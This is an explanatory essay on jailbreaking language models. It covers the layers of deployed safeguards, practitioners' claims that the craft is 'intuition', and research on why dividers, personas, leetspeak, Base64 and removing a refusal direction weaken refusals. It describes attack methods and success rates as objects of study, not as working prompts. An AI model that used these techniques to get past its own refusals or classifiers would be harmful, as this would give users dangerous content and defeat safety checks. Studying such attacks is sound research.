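# Intuition and method in jailbreaking language models: out-of-distribution prompts, dividers, personas and leetspeak

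## What is a jailbreak, and what does it have to get past?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give output its safety training taught it to refuse. The term comes from iPhone owners, who "jailbroke" their phones to install software that Apple did not allow. ChatGPT users borrowed it soon after the chatbot came out in late 2022. Most jailbreaks are plain text, such as a story, a set of instructions or a request in odd spelling. People write them for fun, for prize money, for research and sometimes to do harm. Some of the best-known jailbreak writers say they work almost entirely by intuition.

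### How a model comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A common word like "garden" is usually one token, while a rare or misspelled word breaks into several. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot produces all its text this way, including its refusals.

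Each new token becomes part of the text the model continues, so the opening of an answer strongly influences the rest. When Anthropic tested Claude 4 in 2025, it found that if someone with developer access wrote the start of a harmful answer for the model, the model would sometimes continue it. The developer and blogger Simon Willison highlighted this finding from Anthropic's safety report.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. In the first, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model can then continue almost any kind of document, but it hasn't been trained to refuse requests. The second stage makes it into an assistant. This stage includes safety training, in which developers show the model examples of refusals, or reward it for refusing,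 until a refusal becomes the likely continuation after certain kinds of request.

Refusal is a learned tendency. No line of code checks the topic and stops the answer, and the knowledge from the original training mostly stays in the weights. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, tested six models on questions from 13 forbidden areas, and their results fit this picture. Without a jailbreak, models trained on human feedback resisted the questions fairly well, while Dolly, an early open-source model, answered about 86% of them.

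In the same study, a defence recognised particular phrasings much better than the request underneath. OpenAI's November 2023 update to ChatGPT pushed most of the jailbreak prompts in the collection below a 10% success rate. Shen and colleagues then changed some of the words in the most effective prompts. Changing 1% of the words raised the success rate only from 48% to 52%, but changing 10% raised it to 86%. They suspected an undisclosed safeguard was behind the update, so the weak point may have been something other than the model's own refusals.

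### The layers of a deployed product

A commercial chatbot usually includes more than the model itself. A prompt passes through several layers, usually in the following order.

The first layer is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text to set the assistant's tone, role and some of its limits. Hidden markers show the model which text came from the developer and which from the user. The system prompt is the weakest layer because it works only as more text for the model to continue from. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not treat their exposure as a security problem.

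An input classifier then screens the request. Safeguard classifiers like this one are separate models, usually smaller than the main one, that detect and block harmful content. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. When a classifier blocks a request, the product tells the user and sends the request to an older, less capable model.

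If the request gets through, the model answers or refuses according to its safety training. An output classifier checks the answer. Anthropic's version scores the text at every token as the model produces it, and can stop the answer before it is finished.

Companies add further checks around these four. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, listed several in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*: monitors on the model's written reasoning, probes of its internal activity, and slower reviews of whole accounts. Because of these account reviews, a user whose jailbreak works may still be banned the next day.

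A technique can work on one layer and fail on another. Odd spelling might get a request past an input classifier, but if the model answers in plain English, an output classifier could still catch the answer. A persona might stop the model from refusing but have no effect on a separate classifier, because the persona only changes how the model responds.

People argued about roughly this when Fable 5 came out. A pseudonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" the model and posted screenshots on sensitive subjects, including explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that coaxing a model past its conversational refusals is a long-known weakness, and that the separate classifiers guarding the most dangerous material had not been bypassed. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from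 Fable 5 and that the rest was public information. By contrast, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the model's restriction on cyberattacks had been bypassed within days of the launch.

This quarrel is partly about what "jailbreak" means. If it means anything that defeats the model's training to refuse, then Pliny's genuine examples count. Anthropic was using the word only for something that beats the whole system and gives real help with a dangerous task. Most research on dividers, personas and respelling measures only whether the model refused, so a success there is weak evidence that the technique would work on a product with classifiers around it.

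### What counts as a success

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, describes an attacker who starts with a harmful prompt P that the model M would normally refuse, and applies a transformation T to get a new prompt, T(P). A judge, which can be a person or another model, then decides whether the model's answer, M(T(P)), fulfils the original request, P. The judge never sees T(P), because the transformation may have changed the wording too much for a fair comparison. Judging the answer against P catches a common failure, in which the transformation disguises the request so well that the model answers a different question.

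The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. It depends heavily on how the researchers count. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put 160 forbidden questions to nine models, using 17 kinds of attack and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. AIM, a persona prompt that was among the three most upvoted on an early sharing site, succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 62% on GPT-4. It never succeeded on Llama 3, even though that model answered 39% of the questions when the researchers asked them without a jailbreak.

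The 39% also matters for reading other results. The questions came from companies' usage policies, which forbid many things that a model will readily discuss, so part of any attack's score may come from answers the model would have given anyway. The score also depends on the number of tries. For one method, Chu and colleagues collected 50 answers per question and required only one to succeed, while the other methods got one answer per prompt.

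What the attacker can see also matters. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read answers. One with white-box access also has the model's weights and can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt will help. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) puts a gray-box case between them, where the attacker sees answers and the model's scores for possible next tokens. Of the 17 attacks in *JailbreakRadar*, 12 need only black-box access, including every prompt written by hand and every attack that relies on disguised text. Hobbyists attacking a commercial chatbot nearly always have only black-box access.

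### One answer or a reusable key

Getting one bad answer out of a model is much easier than getting them reliably. A universal jailbreak is one template that works for many different requests, and sometimes for many models. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attack counts as universal only if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The researcher Xander Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, so a single toxic reply is no use to an attacker, who needs a method that keeps producing accurate answers.

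On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on the model because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. The report came from Amazon researchers. Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code, and with some manual work they turned the results into tests of the repairs. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow, non-universal jailbreak at most, and said that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal one. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who saw the report, went further and argued that the model was doing ordinary defensive work. Universal jailbreaks have been found in leading models, though. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* mentions one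 that got help with cyberattacks from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Jailbreakers also classify jailbreaks by the number of messages they take. In the notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview with Pliny and a collaborator, a "hard" jailbreak is a template that works in a single input, while a "soft" one unfolds over many turns. The soft kind starts innocently and moves in small steps, and each of the model's answers becomes part of the text it continues from. Hard jailbreaks are easy to copy, share and test on many questions. Soft ones are harder to study because they depend on how the person responds to each reply, which also leaves more room for skill.

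Prompt injection is a different attack that is often confused with jailbreaking. Willison coined the term, and in Willison (2024) he complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguish the two attacks by where the text comes from. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection targets an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with text from another source, such as a web page or an email.

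Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, harmlessly demonstrated the second kind in 2023. He added white text on a white background to his own web page, listing Roko's Basilisk, an evil AI from a thought experiment, among his friends. A day or two later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated the claim. Nobody had asked Bing for anything it was trained to refuse. People still use the terms differently. The firm Pillar Security points out that two standard catalogues of AI threats, from OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection.

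### From sharing sites to bounties

Hobbyists shared jailbreaks publicly from the start. Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set up a website called Jailbreak Chat, where he collected prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own. Visitors voted them up or down according to how well they worked. Albert told Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, that getting a forbidden answer was like unlocking the next level of a video game. The votes were a crude test of which prompts worked, and the results went out of date quickly. By April a popular "evil confidant" persona worked only occasionally on the newly released GPT-4.

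Shen and colleagues measured the size of this scene by collecting 15,140 prompts, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt. They came from 803 accounts, nearly four in five of which shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, and from September most new jailbreaks appeared on general prompt-sharing sites such as FlowGPT.

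The people behind those 28 accounts revised the same prompts for months, so they were learning something, even if they never wrote down what it was. They could also copy other people's prompts, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from their own skill.

Companies soon saw a use for such people in red teaming, which means attacking a system, with its owner's consent or for research, to find its weaknesses. In spring 2023 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and said the company was considering a bounty programme. By late 2025 Pliny's group BT6 had 28 vetted members, and a related Discord server had 40,000. Some of these people dislike the companies' terms. Pliny, for example, sat out a $30,000 Anthropic challenge in a dispute that included a demand for open data. Others compete for money. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*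 (Kahn, 2026) reported a $300,000 prize fund for attacks on leading companies' models.

With money and regulators involved, someone has to decide how bad a given jailbreak is. The draft scale that Anthropic published in 2026 scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores lower for ease of use than one that works on the first try. By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system with similar criteria (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

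Jailbreakers often describe three kinds of technique when they explain their methods. Token disruption breaks up the text with unusual symbols, often in a divider, which is a string of symbols that the writer puts in the prompt or asks for in the answer. Persona framing asks the model to speak as a character or in some role other than its usual assistant. Stylised text changes the form of the words but leaves the meaning recoverable, as in ciphers, verse or leetspeak. Leetspeak swaps letters for similar-looking digits, so "water the garden" becomes "w4t3r th3 g4rd3n".

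## Where does the claim that jailbreaking is "99% intuition" come from?

The phrase comes from Pliny the Liberator, in a Latent Space podcast interview released on 16 December 2025. Pliny thought that writing jailbreak prompts "really is just 99% intuition". A host looking through Pliny's published prompts had asked how they decide what goes into one, and Pliny said they form a bond with the model and get a sense of how it will process an input. Pliny works almost entirely through a chat window, where the layers behind it aren't visible, so they have only intuition to guide them. Some technical knowledge helps, such as knowing that there is a system prompt, but it matters more in security work on whole products.

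Pliny seems to have used "99%" to mean "nearly all", both here and just before, when giving the share of their time spent on chat windows. The figure isn't a measurement. Latent Space's show notes then listed "99% intuition and bonding with the model" among the episode's topics and left out the remark about technical knowledge.

In the same answer, Pliny described a method of trial and error. They might first see whether the model goes along with an imagined world. If it doesn't, they change how the text is written, using odd syntax, letters in bubbles, leetspeak or French, and move further from ordinary writing until something works. Pliny gave no rule for choosing what to try next, so that choice presumably relies on intuition.

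### The question about dividers

Pliny did explain how a divider works. They said it "discombobulates the token stream" by adding unusual tokens, and the model then goes through a kind of reset. Pliny called this "steered chaos" and said that it takes the model out of distribution, "because distribution is boring". They didn't say which training distribution they meant, but it was probably that of the later, assistant training, because they went on to complain about chatbots built for spreadsheets and business customers.

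One of the hosts then asked whether there was a science to how Pliny picks the dividers, or whether they were just favourite tokens that happened to work. The guests joked that they go on a spiritual retreat and take ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew. The host said they were more or less giving ayahuasca to the models too, Pliny agreed, and the talk moved on to steered chaos. Nobody explained why one string of symbols should work better than another.

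Pliny also gave a second explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the first. Their dividers often contain their own name or catchphrases, and they believe AI companies have trained so heavily on Pliny's public collection of prompts that these phrases are now embedded in the weights. As evidence, they mentioned their divider turning up in unrelated WhatsApp messages. But if a model has seen a string often enough to write it unasked, the string can't work by being unlike the training data. Only tests that remove or replace the divider can separate the two explanations.

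### The same person in 2024

Pliny had described their skills differently a year and a half earlier. On 13 May 2024, about four hours after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, Pliny posted a jailbreak for it that used both a divider and leetspeak. When the technology news site VentureBeat (2024) asked how they had become good at jailbreaking, Pliny named six things: creativity, pattern-watching, practice, broad knowledge, strong intuition and an open mind.

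Pliny's approach to a new model also sounded more orderly, close to a checklist. They would see whether the model was open to role-play, how it wrote poems and songs, whether it could translate or decode text, and what its system prompt might be. Much of this corresponds to personas and stylised text.

The two interviews don't have to conflict. Someone who has watched patterns for long enough may stop noticing that they are doing it and call the result intuition. In that case, the "99% intuition" claim describes how the work feels after years of practice, and a beginner would need something other than intuition.

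### What other practitioners told researchers

Pliny is just one unusually successful jailbreaker. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed a wider group of 28 people about how they attack language models. They held the interviews by video in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They began with the most active people in online discussions, asked each one to suggest others, and stopped when new interviews added little. The participants included Simon Willison, professors, software engineers, professional red teamers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. PLOS ONE published the study in January 2025, and by then many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models.

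The researchers used grounded theory, a method in which they build a theory from what people tell them instead of testing one they already have. They recorded 1,603 minutes of video and labelled more than 2,000 passages with 265 tags, which they then grouped into categories. They also asked participants to share their screens and attack a model while talking, because people can often show a skill they can't describe. The method suits discovery, but it can't measure how much of jailbreaking is intuition, and the researchers mostly avoided counting how many participants held a given view.

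Inie and colleagues concluded that this kind of red teaming tests limits, is done by hand and without malice, depends on a community and calls for an "alchemist mindset". They chose to interview people who write their own prompts and left out automated attacks, so the finding that the work is done by hand can't show that a program would do worse.

The comparison to alchemy came from the participants. One rejected the word "toolbox", because people know what a tool does, and described their own collection as more like a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents. They thought it healthy to treat the whole thing as magic, since that kept them from believing their own hype. Another said that much of the skill lay in snap judgements about which techniques would work.

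But the same interviews gave the researchers enough material for a catalogue of 12 strategies and 35 techniques. These fall into five families:

- changes to the language of the prompt, including code, encodings and odd tokens
- rhetoric, such as persuasion or distraction
- imagined worlds with different rules
- fiction, including personas and verse
- stratagems, such as asking again or starting a fresh chat

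Most of the technique names are the participants' own words, so they can describe at least part of their skill.

Some of them could also explain their methods. One participant wrote prompts in formal, correctly spelled English, reasoning that badly written questions on the internet tend to get bad answers and that a model trained on such text will continue the pattern. Another described following a written procedure, which was to draw a grid with groups of people who might suffer from a model's bias along one side and types of attack along the other, then test each combination.

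Pliny's collaborator John V boasted on the podcast that hackers had used slow, many-turn jailbreaks long before researchers published on them, and the interviews also support this. One of the 28 participants described doing it by the start of 2023. They asked a model how to get more paper clips, then kept asking for more until it was explaining how to turn all the matter on Earth into paper clips. Inie and colleagues point out that researchers later called the same technique "foot in the door".

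Most participants had no organised way to keep track of their prompts or the models' answers, and many thought they should have one. They described scattered notes and half-sorted documents. One participant, asked whether any model could be made to misbehave, could not think of a time when their team had failed. It is hard to know how reliable such a memory is without a record of the failures.

Leon Derczynski, one of the study's three authors, works at the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which draws on the interviews, calls the work "artisanal". A red teamer may sense that a model is about to refuse and back off, or sense that it is about to give in and keep pushing, and each attempt adds to both "conscious expertise and unconscious intuition". NVIDIA also considers repeatability "not interesting" when the aim is to discover new weaknesses, because one occurrence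 is enough to show that a failure is possible. Still, once people have found an exploit by hand, the company stores it in garak, its open-source testing tool, and runs it against other models.

### Beginners and experienced users

Interviews with skilled people can't show what the skill adds without a comparison with beginners on the same task. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with 92 ChatGPT users recruited through social media and word of mouth. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below out of 10, and the researchers called them novices. The other half, the "experts", rated theirs at 6 or above. In each half, 23 people could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts and 23 could not.

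Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They saw no example jailbreaks beforehand, could try as often as they liked, and started a new conversation for each attempt. The researchers then graded the model's answers by hand for detail.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, and 21 went on to make small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions. All of these attempts failed. Only 11 of the experts tried the direct request, and it failed for them too, so the later successes were not answers that GPT-3.5 would have given to a direct request.

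Many novices then discovered disguised motives and role-play without copying anyone, and their prompts were more varied than the experts'. Some presented the request as a way of protecting people, which the researchers had not seen before, and everyone who tried this succeeded at least once. Of the experts, 41 imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing even the characters' names.

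Experience still helped. Experts were more likely to get detailed answers and to succeed in several different ways, while some novices never got past a refusal. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. On this task, experience seems to have saved people some useless first attempts and given them a stock of known prompts to adapt, but it is harder to tell whether it gave them better intuition.

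The study also differs greatly from Pliny's jailbreaking. It used one request on one model that is now very old. The participants rated their own expertise, and few gave themselves 8 or above.

### Four claims in one slogan

"99% intuition" can mean at least four things, and any of them could be true without the others.

The claim can mean that people find jailbreaks by feel. Recordings of skilled people at work would support this if their next move was usually a good one and followed no rule that anyone could state. Logs that showed them trying familiar prompts one after another would count against it. The evidence so far is mixed. NVIDIA's red teamers describe sensing when to push, but most of the experts in the user study adapted prompts they already knew. Pliny told Latent Space that they did the same in Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge, modifying an old template because Anthropic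 had trained heavily against the original. Feel may guide how people modify a prompt more than which prompt they start from.

A different claim is that the makers of jailbreaks can't say why they work. One can test this by asking them for an explanation and using it to predict which changes will break the prompt. If the predictions hold, the makers understand more than the claim suggests; otherwise, they have a skill without a correct theory of it. After the experiment by Yu and colleagues, participants proposed two methods they had not tried, each with a plausible psychological reason behind it. They suggested offering the model a choice between the real request and a much worse one, in the hope that it would choose the lesser evil, or moving step by step from a harmless request to the harmful one. In a small test by the researchers, the model refused both requests when offered the choice,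 and it stopped cooperating halfway through the step-by-step method. The step-by-step method had worked for the paper-clip enthusiast, so a sound general idea can still fail on a particular model and request.

People may also mean that no written procedure does as well as a skilled person. Only a contest with the same requests, models, judge and number of tries can settle that. Yu and colleagues built a simple program in which one model reworded a failed prompt, the target model answered, and another model scored the answer for harm. They gave the program 766 failed prompts from the user study, and it made 729 of them work. This counts against the claim, although the comparison was uneven, because the program had up to 100 rounds for each prompt and its rewordings came from jailbreaks that people had written. Later contests between people and programs are a better test. A simpler one would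 be to give beginners written instructions and see whether they catch up with the experts. Members of Pliny's Discord server have told Pliny that they learned to jailbreak there, which suggests that some of the skill can be taught.

Finally, the claim could mean that results don't repeat. Testing this requires sending the same prompt many times to the same version of a model, then having someone else repeat the test. The practitioners in the study by Inie and colleagues called their prompts fragile and said that what worked one day might fail the next. Pliny told VentureBeat that when people reported a dead jailbreak, "a few retries" or a couple of changed words would bring it back. These remarks have little to do with intuition, since the same prompt can fail and then succeed because companies update their products and the software picks each token partly at random. A prompt that works 12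 times in 100 looks unreliable to anyone who tries it once, but that rate may be quite stable. Pliny also specialises in universal jailbreaks, which have to work consistently. Even if someone finds one by intuition, others can copy and paste it.

### Why skilled people are poor witnesses to their own skill

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but can't fully put into words. Most cyclists, for example, couldn't explain how they keep a bicycle upright. Inie and colleagues think that prompt writing depends on tacit knowledge, and that researchers lose part of the craft when they reduce it to an automated process. This is believable because people learn patterns from large amounts of feedback. A chatbot answers within seconds, so a dedicated jailbreaker can see the results of thousands of small experiments in a year.

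Tacit knowledge doesn't have to be mysterious, though, and some of it can be wrong. Its quality depends partly on the feedback people learn from, and anyone who learns from an unreliable judge will pick up some false lessons. Pliny complained that the automated judge in Anthropic's challenge passed bad answers and failed good ones, and compared it to an arcade game with a broken sensor.

A successful jailbreak shows that the whole prompt worked, but it is much weaker evidence about which part mattered. Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak contained a divider, leetspeak and a number of specific instructions, and one success can't show how much each contributed. Suppose a prompt works one time in five, whatever divider it contains. Someone who tries five different dividers has about a two in three chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), and will naturally credit the divider used in that attempt.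 They'll use it again, the prompt will sometimes work again, and their belief in the divider will grow. People also share their successes more readily than their failures.

The remedy is to change one part of a prompt at a time and count the results over many attempts. Yu and colleagues did this with a persona prompt that worked on many requests. Removing certain statements cut its success rate by almost half, while renaming the character the model was supposed to play made little difference. Hobbyists had circulated many versions of one famous persona that differed only in the character's name, and these versions all worked about equally well.

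## Why would an out-of-distribution prompt weaken a refusal?

Pliny explains dividers by saying that they take a model "out of distribution". A prompt is out of distribution when it is unlike the examples the model was trained on. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a more careful explanation, proposing that safety training fails in two ways, only one of which depends on unfamiliar prompts. Much of the later research on why jailbreaks work starts from this paper.

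### Two ways for safety training to fail

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can set these aims against each other, a failure that Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. One method they studied was to instruct the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase. The model tends to follow this instruction because it is harmless in itself. In ordinary text, a refusal hardly ever comes after such a phrase, so the most likely continuation is an answer.

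Mismatched generalisation, which needs no such conflict, arises because the original training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore learn to read some kinds of writing without learning to refuse requests written that way. The main example in the study is Base64, a code that computers use to send data as plain characters. In Base64, "water the garden" becomes "d2F0ZXIgdGhlIGdhcmRlbg==". GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 in its original training to follow instructions written in it, but its safety training probably contained no such instructions.

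Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a plain request as a control, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all from spring 2023. Their 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, so the companies had had a chance to train against them. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into refusals, successes and unclear cases, such as answers to a different question. With 32 requests, each one accounts for about three percentage points, so small differences mean little.

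The best evidence for competing objectives comes from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. With GPT-4, the cheerful opening worked on 22% of the requests, but a plain "Hello!" worked on only 6%. A prompt that banned the words refusals usually contain worked on 25%, while one that reversed the rules to invite apologies and disclaimers worked on none. The two prompts in each pair look about equally unusual, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference.

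Base64 worked on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 when both the question and the answer were encoded, 9% when only the question was, and 6% when only the answer was. Wei and colleagues think this is because the part of the answer that GPT-4 has already written affects whether it goes on to refuse. So even the standard example of mismatched generalisation depends partly on the form of the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, was safer here because it mostly couldn't read Base64. Its answers were unclear 91% of the time, and the attack worked on only 3% of requests.

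Combinations of methods were much stronger. The best ones succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. The researchers then tried their top three methods on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks, and the best rates were about the same, at 93% and 89%. For each of the original 32 requests, at least one of the 28 methods worked on each model, although trying that many methods gives an attacker many chances.

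Claude v1.3 also showed that safety training can block a technique it covers. AIM, the persona prompt from Jailbreak Chat, worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Every other role-play prompt from the site that relied on a persona alone also failed on Claude. Claude even refused a harmless request inside one of these role-plays, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the format, whatever the request. Base64 still worked on 38% of the requests with Claude.

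Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. A larger model can read more kinds of text, and safety training has to cover all of them. Competing objectives are built into the training itself. OpenAI's published method for InstructGPT, on which GPT-4 was based, rewards the model for good answers but penalises it for moving too far from the original model, so developers trade safety against the model's earlier behaviour even during safety training.

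The theory has lasted but is still hard to test. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or training data of GPT-4 and Claude, so they could confirm it only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as poorly understood, and tried to refine the theory by examining which kinds of language a model's training had covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model can resist individually.

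The two categories also overlap. Wei and colleagues classify a request to answer without long words as competing objectives, because the model's usual refusals contain many long words. They classify a request to answer in JSON, a data format, as mismatched generalisation. Both requests ask for an unusual style, and either explanation could fit either case.

### The refusal direction

Open-weight models offer a more direct test, because anyone can inspect their activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent the tokens it reads. Researchers can treat each list as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, then check whether harmful and harmless requests end up in different places.

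They do. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just after the end of each instruction. Then they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

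The result, r, is an arrow pointing from the harmless group towards the harmful one. The researchers calculated an arrow for each layer at several token positions, and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. They called it the refusal direction.

The researchers tested whether this direction causes refusals by changing it while the models were running. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction from the activations reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe answers. The models also refused harmless requests when the direction was added. For example, Gemma 7B, a small Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

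Erasing the direction did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 points. This is further evidence that safety training does not remove a model's knowledge.

A single direction doesn't fully explain refusal, though. Arditi and colleagues also permanently removed the direction from some models and tested them with and without their default system prompts. The largest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests without its system prompt but only 4.4% with it, so something in the model could still prevent harmful answers after the direction was gone. For the largest Qwen model, the system prompt made almost no difference. The researchers also warned that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and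 that their results might not apply to the largest commercial models.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing because a request is unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, and those for safety and content rules were closer to one another than to the rest. Pushing a model along any of them still had much the same effect. The model refused more of the requests it should refuse, but also more harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a common core shared by the different kinds of refusal, with extra features that shape the style of each.

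*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes two further complications from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Researchers still use the basic method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied it to the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. As its title indicates, even an ordinary format can weaken refusals, in this case making the model answer with a letter, as in a multiple-choice test.

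### A toy example

Suppose a company has trained a chatbot to refuse questions about watering gardens. We'll give its activations only four numbers to keep the arithmetic short. The first two are involved in refusal, the third measures how clearly the model has identified the topic as watering, and the fourth measures how odd the text looks. All the numbers here are invented.

The refusal direction is r = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). To measure how far a prompt's activations, a, point in that direction, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. This is called a dot product:

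refusal score = a · r = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + a₃r₃ + a₄r₄

For the plain question "How do I water the garden?", the activations are (3, 1, 2, 0), so the score is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0. The chatbot refuses whenever the score is above 2.

| Prompt | Activations | Refusal score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain question | (3, 1, 2, 0) | 3.0 | Refuses |
| "What do thirsty flower beds need on a dry evening?" | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 1.4 | Answers |
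| The plain question followed by random symbols | (2.9, 0.9, 2, 4) | 2.9 | Refuses |
| The question scrambled beyond recognition | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 4) | 0.7 | Doesn't understand |

The question about flower beds lowers the score by 1.6 and leaves the topic number at 2, so the model still has the information it needs to answer. The random symbols move the activations further overall, but nearly all of that movement is in the number for oddness, which doesn't affect the score. Scrambling the question removes both the refusal and the question's meaning.

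In a real model, a higher score makes the opening words of a refusal more likely, but there is no single threshold, and other directions matter too. Still, Arditi and colleagues saw something close to the random-symbols case in Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful instructions and added either a string of random tokens or an adversarial suffix, which is a nonsense-looking string that a program has optimised to prevent refusals. The activations still pointed strongly in the refusal direction after the random string, but looked much like those for harmless instructions after the adversarial suffix.

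Part of the reason lies in the attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens. The heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally concentrated on the harmful instruction. The optimised suffix shifted their attention to itself, while the random suffix shifted it much less. This was one suffix on one small model, but it shows that two equally meaningless strings of the same length can have very different effects.

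### Do different jailbreaks work in the same way?

If all jailbreaks lower the same score, one theory might explain personas, dividers and respelling. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found some support for this (*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, 2024). They tested 25 kinds of jailbreak on four open models with 352 harmful questions. For each kind that worked well, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", the average change that the jailbreak made to a model's activations.

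The researchers then took successful jailbreaks of many kinds and subtracted one kind's vector while the model was answering. This stopped most jailbreaks of the other kinds too, which would be unlikely if each kind worked differently. Depending on the vector and the model, between 0% and 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same size. Adding the vectors to plain harmful questions made the model Vicuna 13B give harmful answers in 34% to 83% of cases, compared with 3% for a random vector.

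Despite this result, the jailbreaks might work in different ways. Every successful jailbreak ends with the model not refusing, so every jailbreak vector probably includes some movement away from refusal. Subtracting any of these vectors would push the model back towards refusing, however the original prompt had worked. The study also left out Base64 and the simple letter-shifting cipher ROT13, so it can't show whether heavily disguised text works like the rest.

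Ball and colleagues also tested the popular explanation that jailbreaks make a harmful request look harmless to the model. They calculated a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful questions with harmless versions that kept most of the same words. Most of the successful jailbreaks reduced the activations' match with this direction, but the size of the reduction predicted success poorly. Hiding the question among poetry-writing tasks caused one of the largest reductions, yet it worked on only 33% of questions with Vicuna 13B. An "evil confidant" persona caused a smaller reduction in Qwen 14B and worked on 97% of questions.

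Some of the loss of "harmfulness" that Ball and colleagues measured may have been a loss of refusal, because they took the activations at the end of the question, where Arditi and colleagues had found the signal for refusal. When Ball and colleagues recalculated the harmfulness direction using every token of the question, the reductions were smaller in three of the four models. This explanation would also fit the later finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

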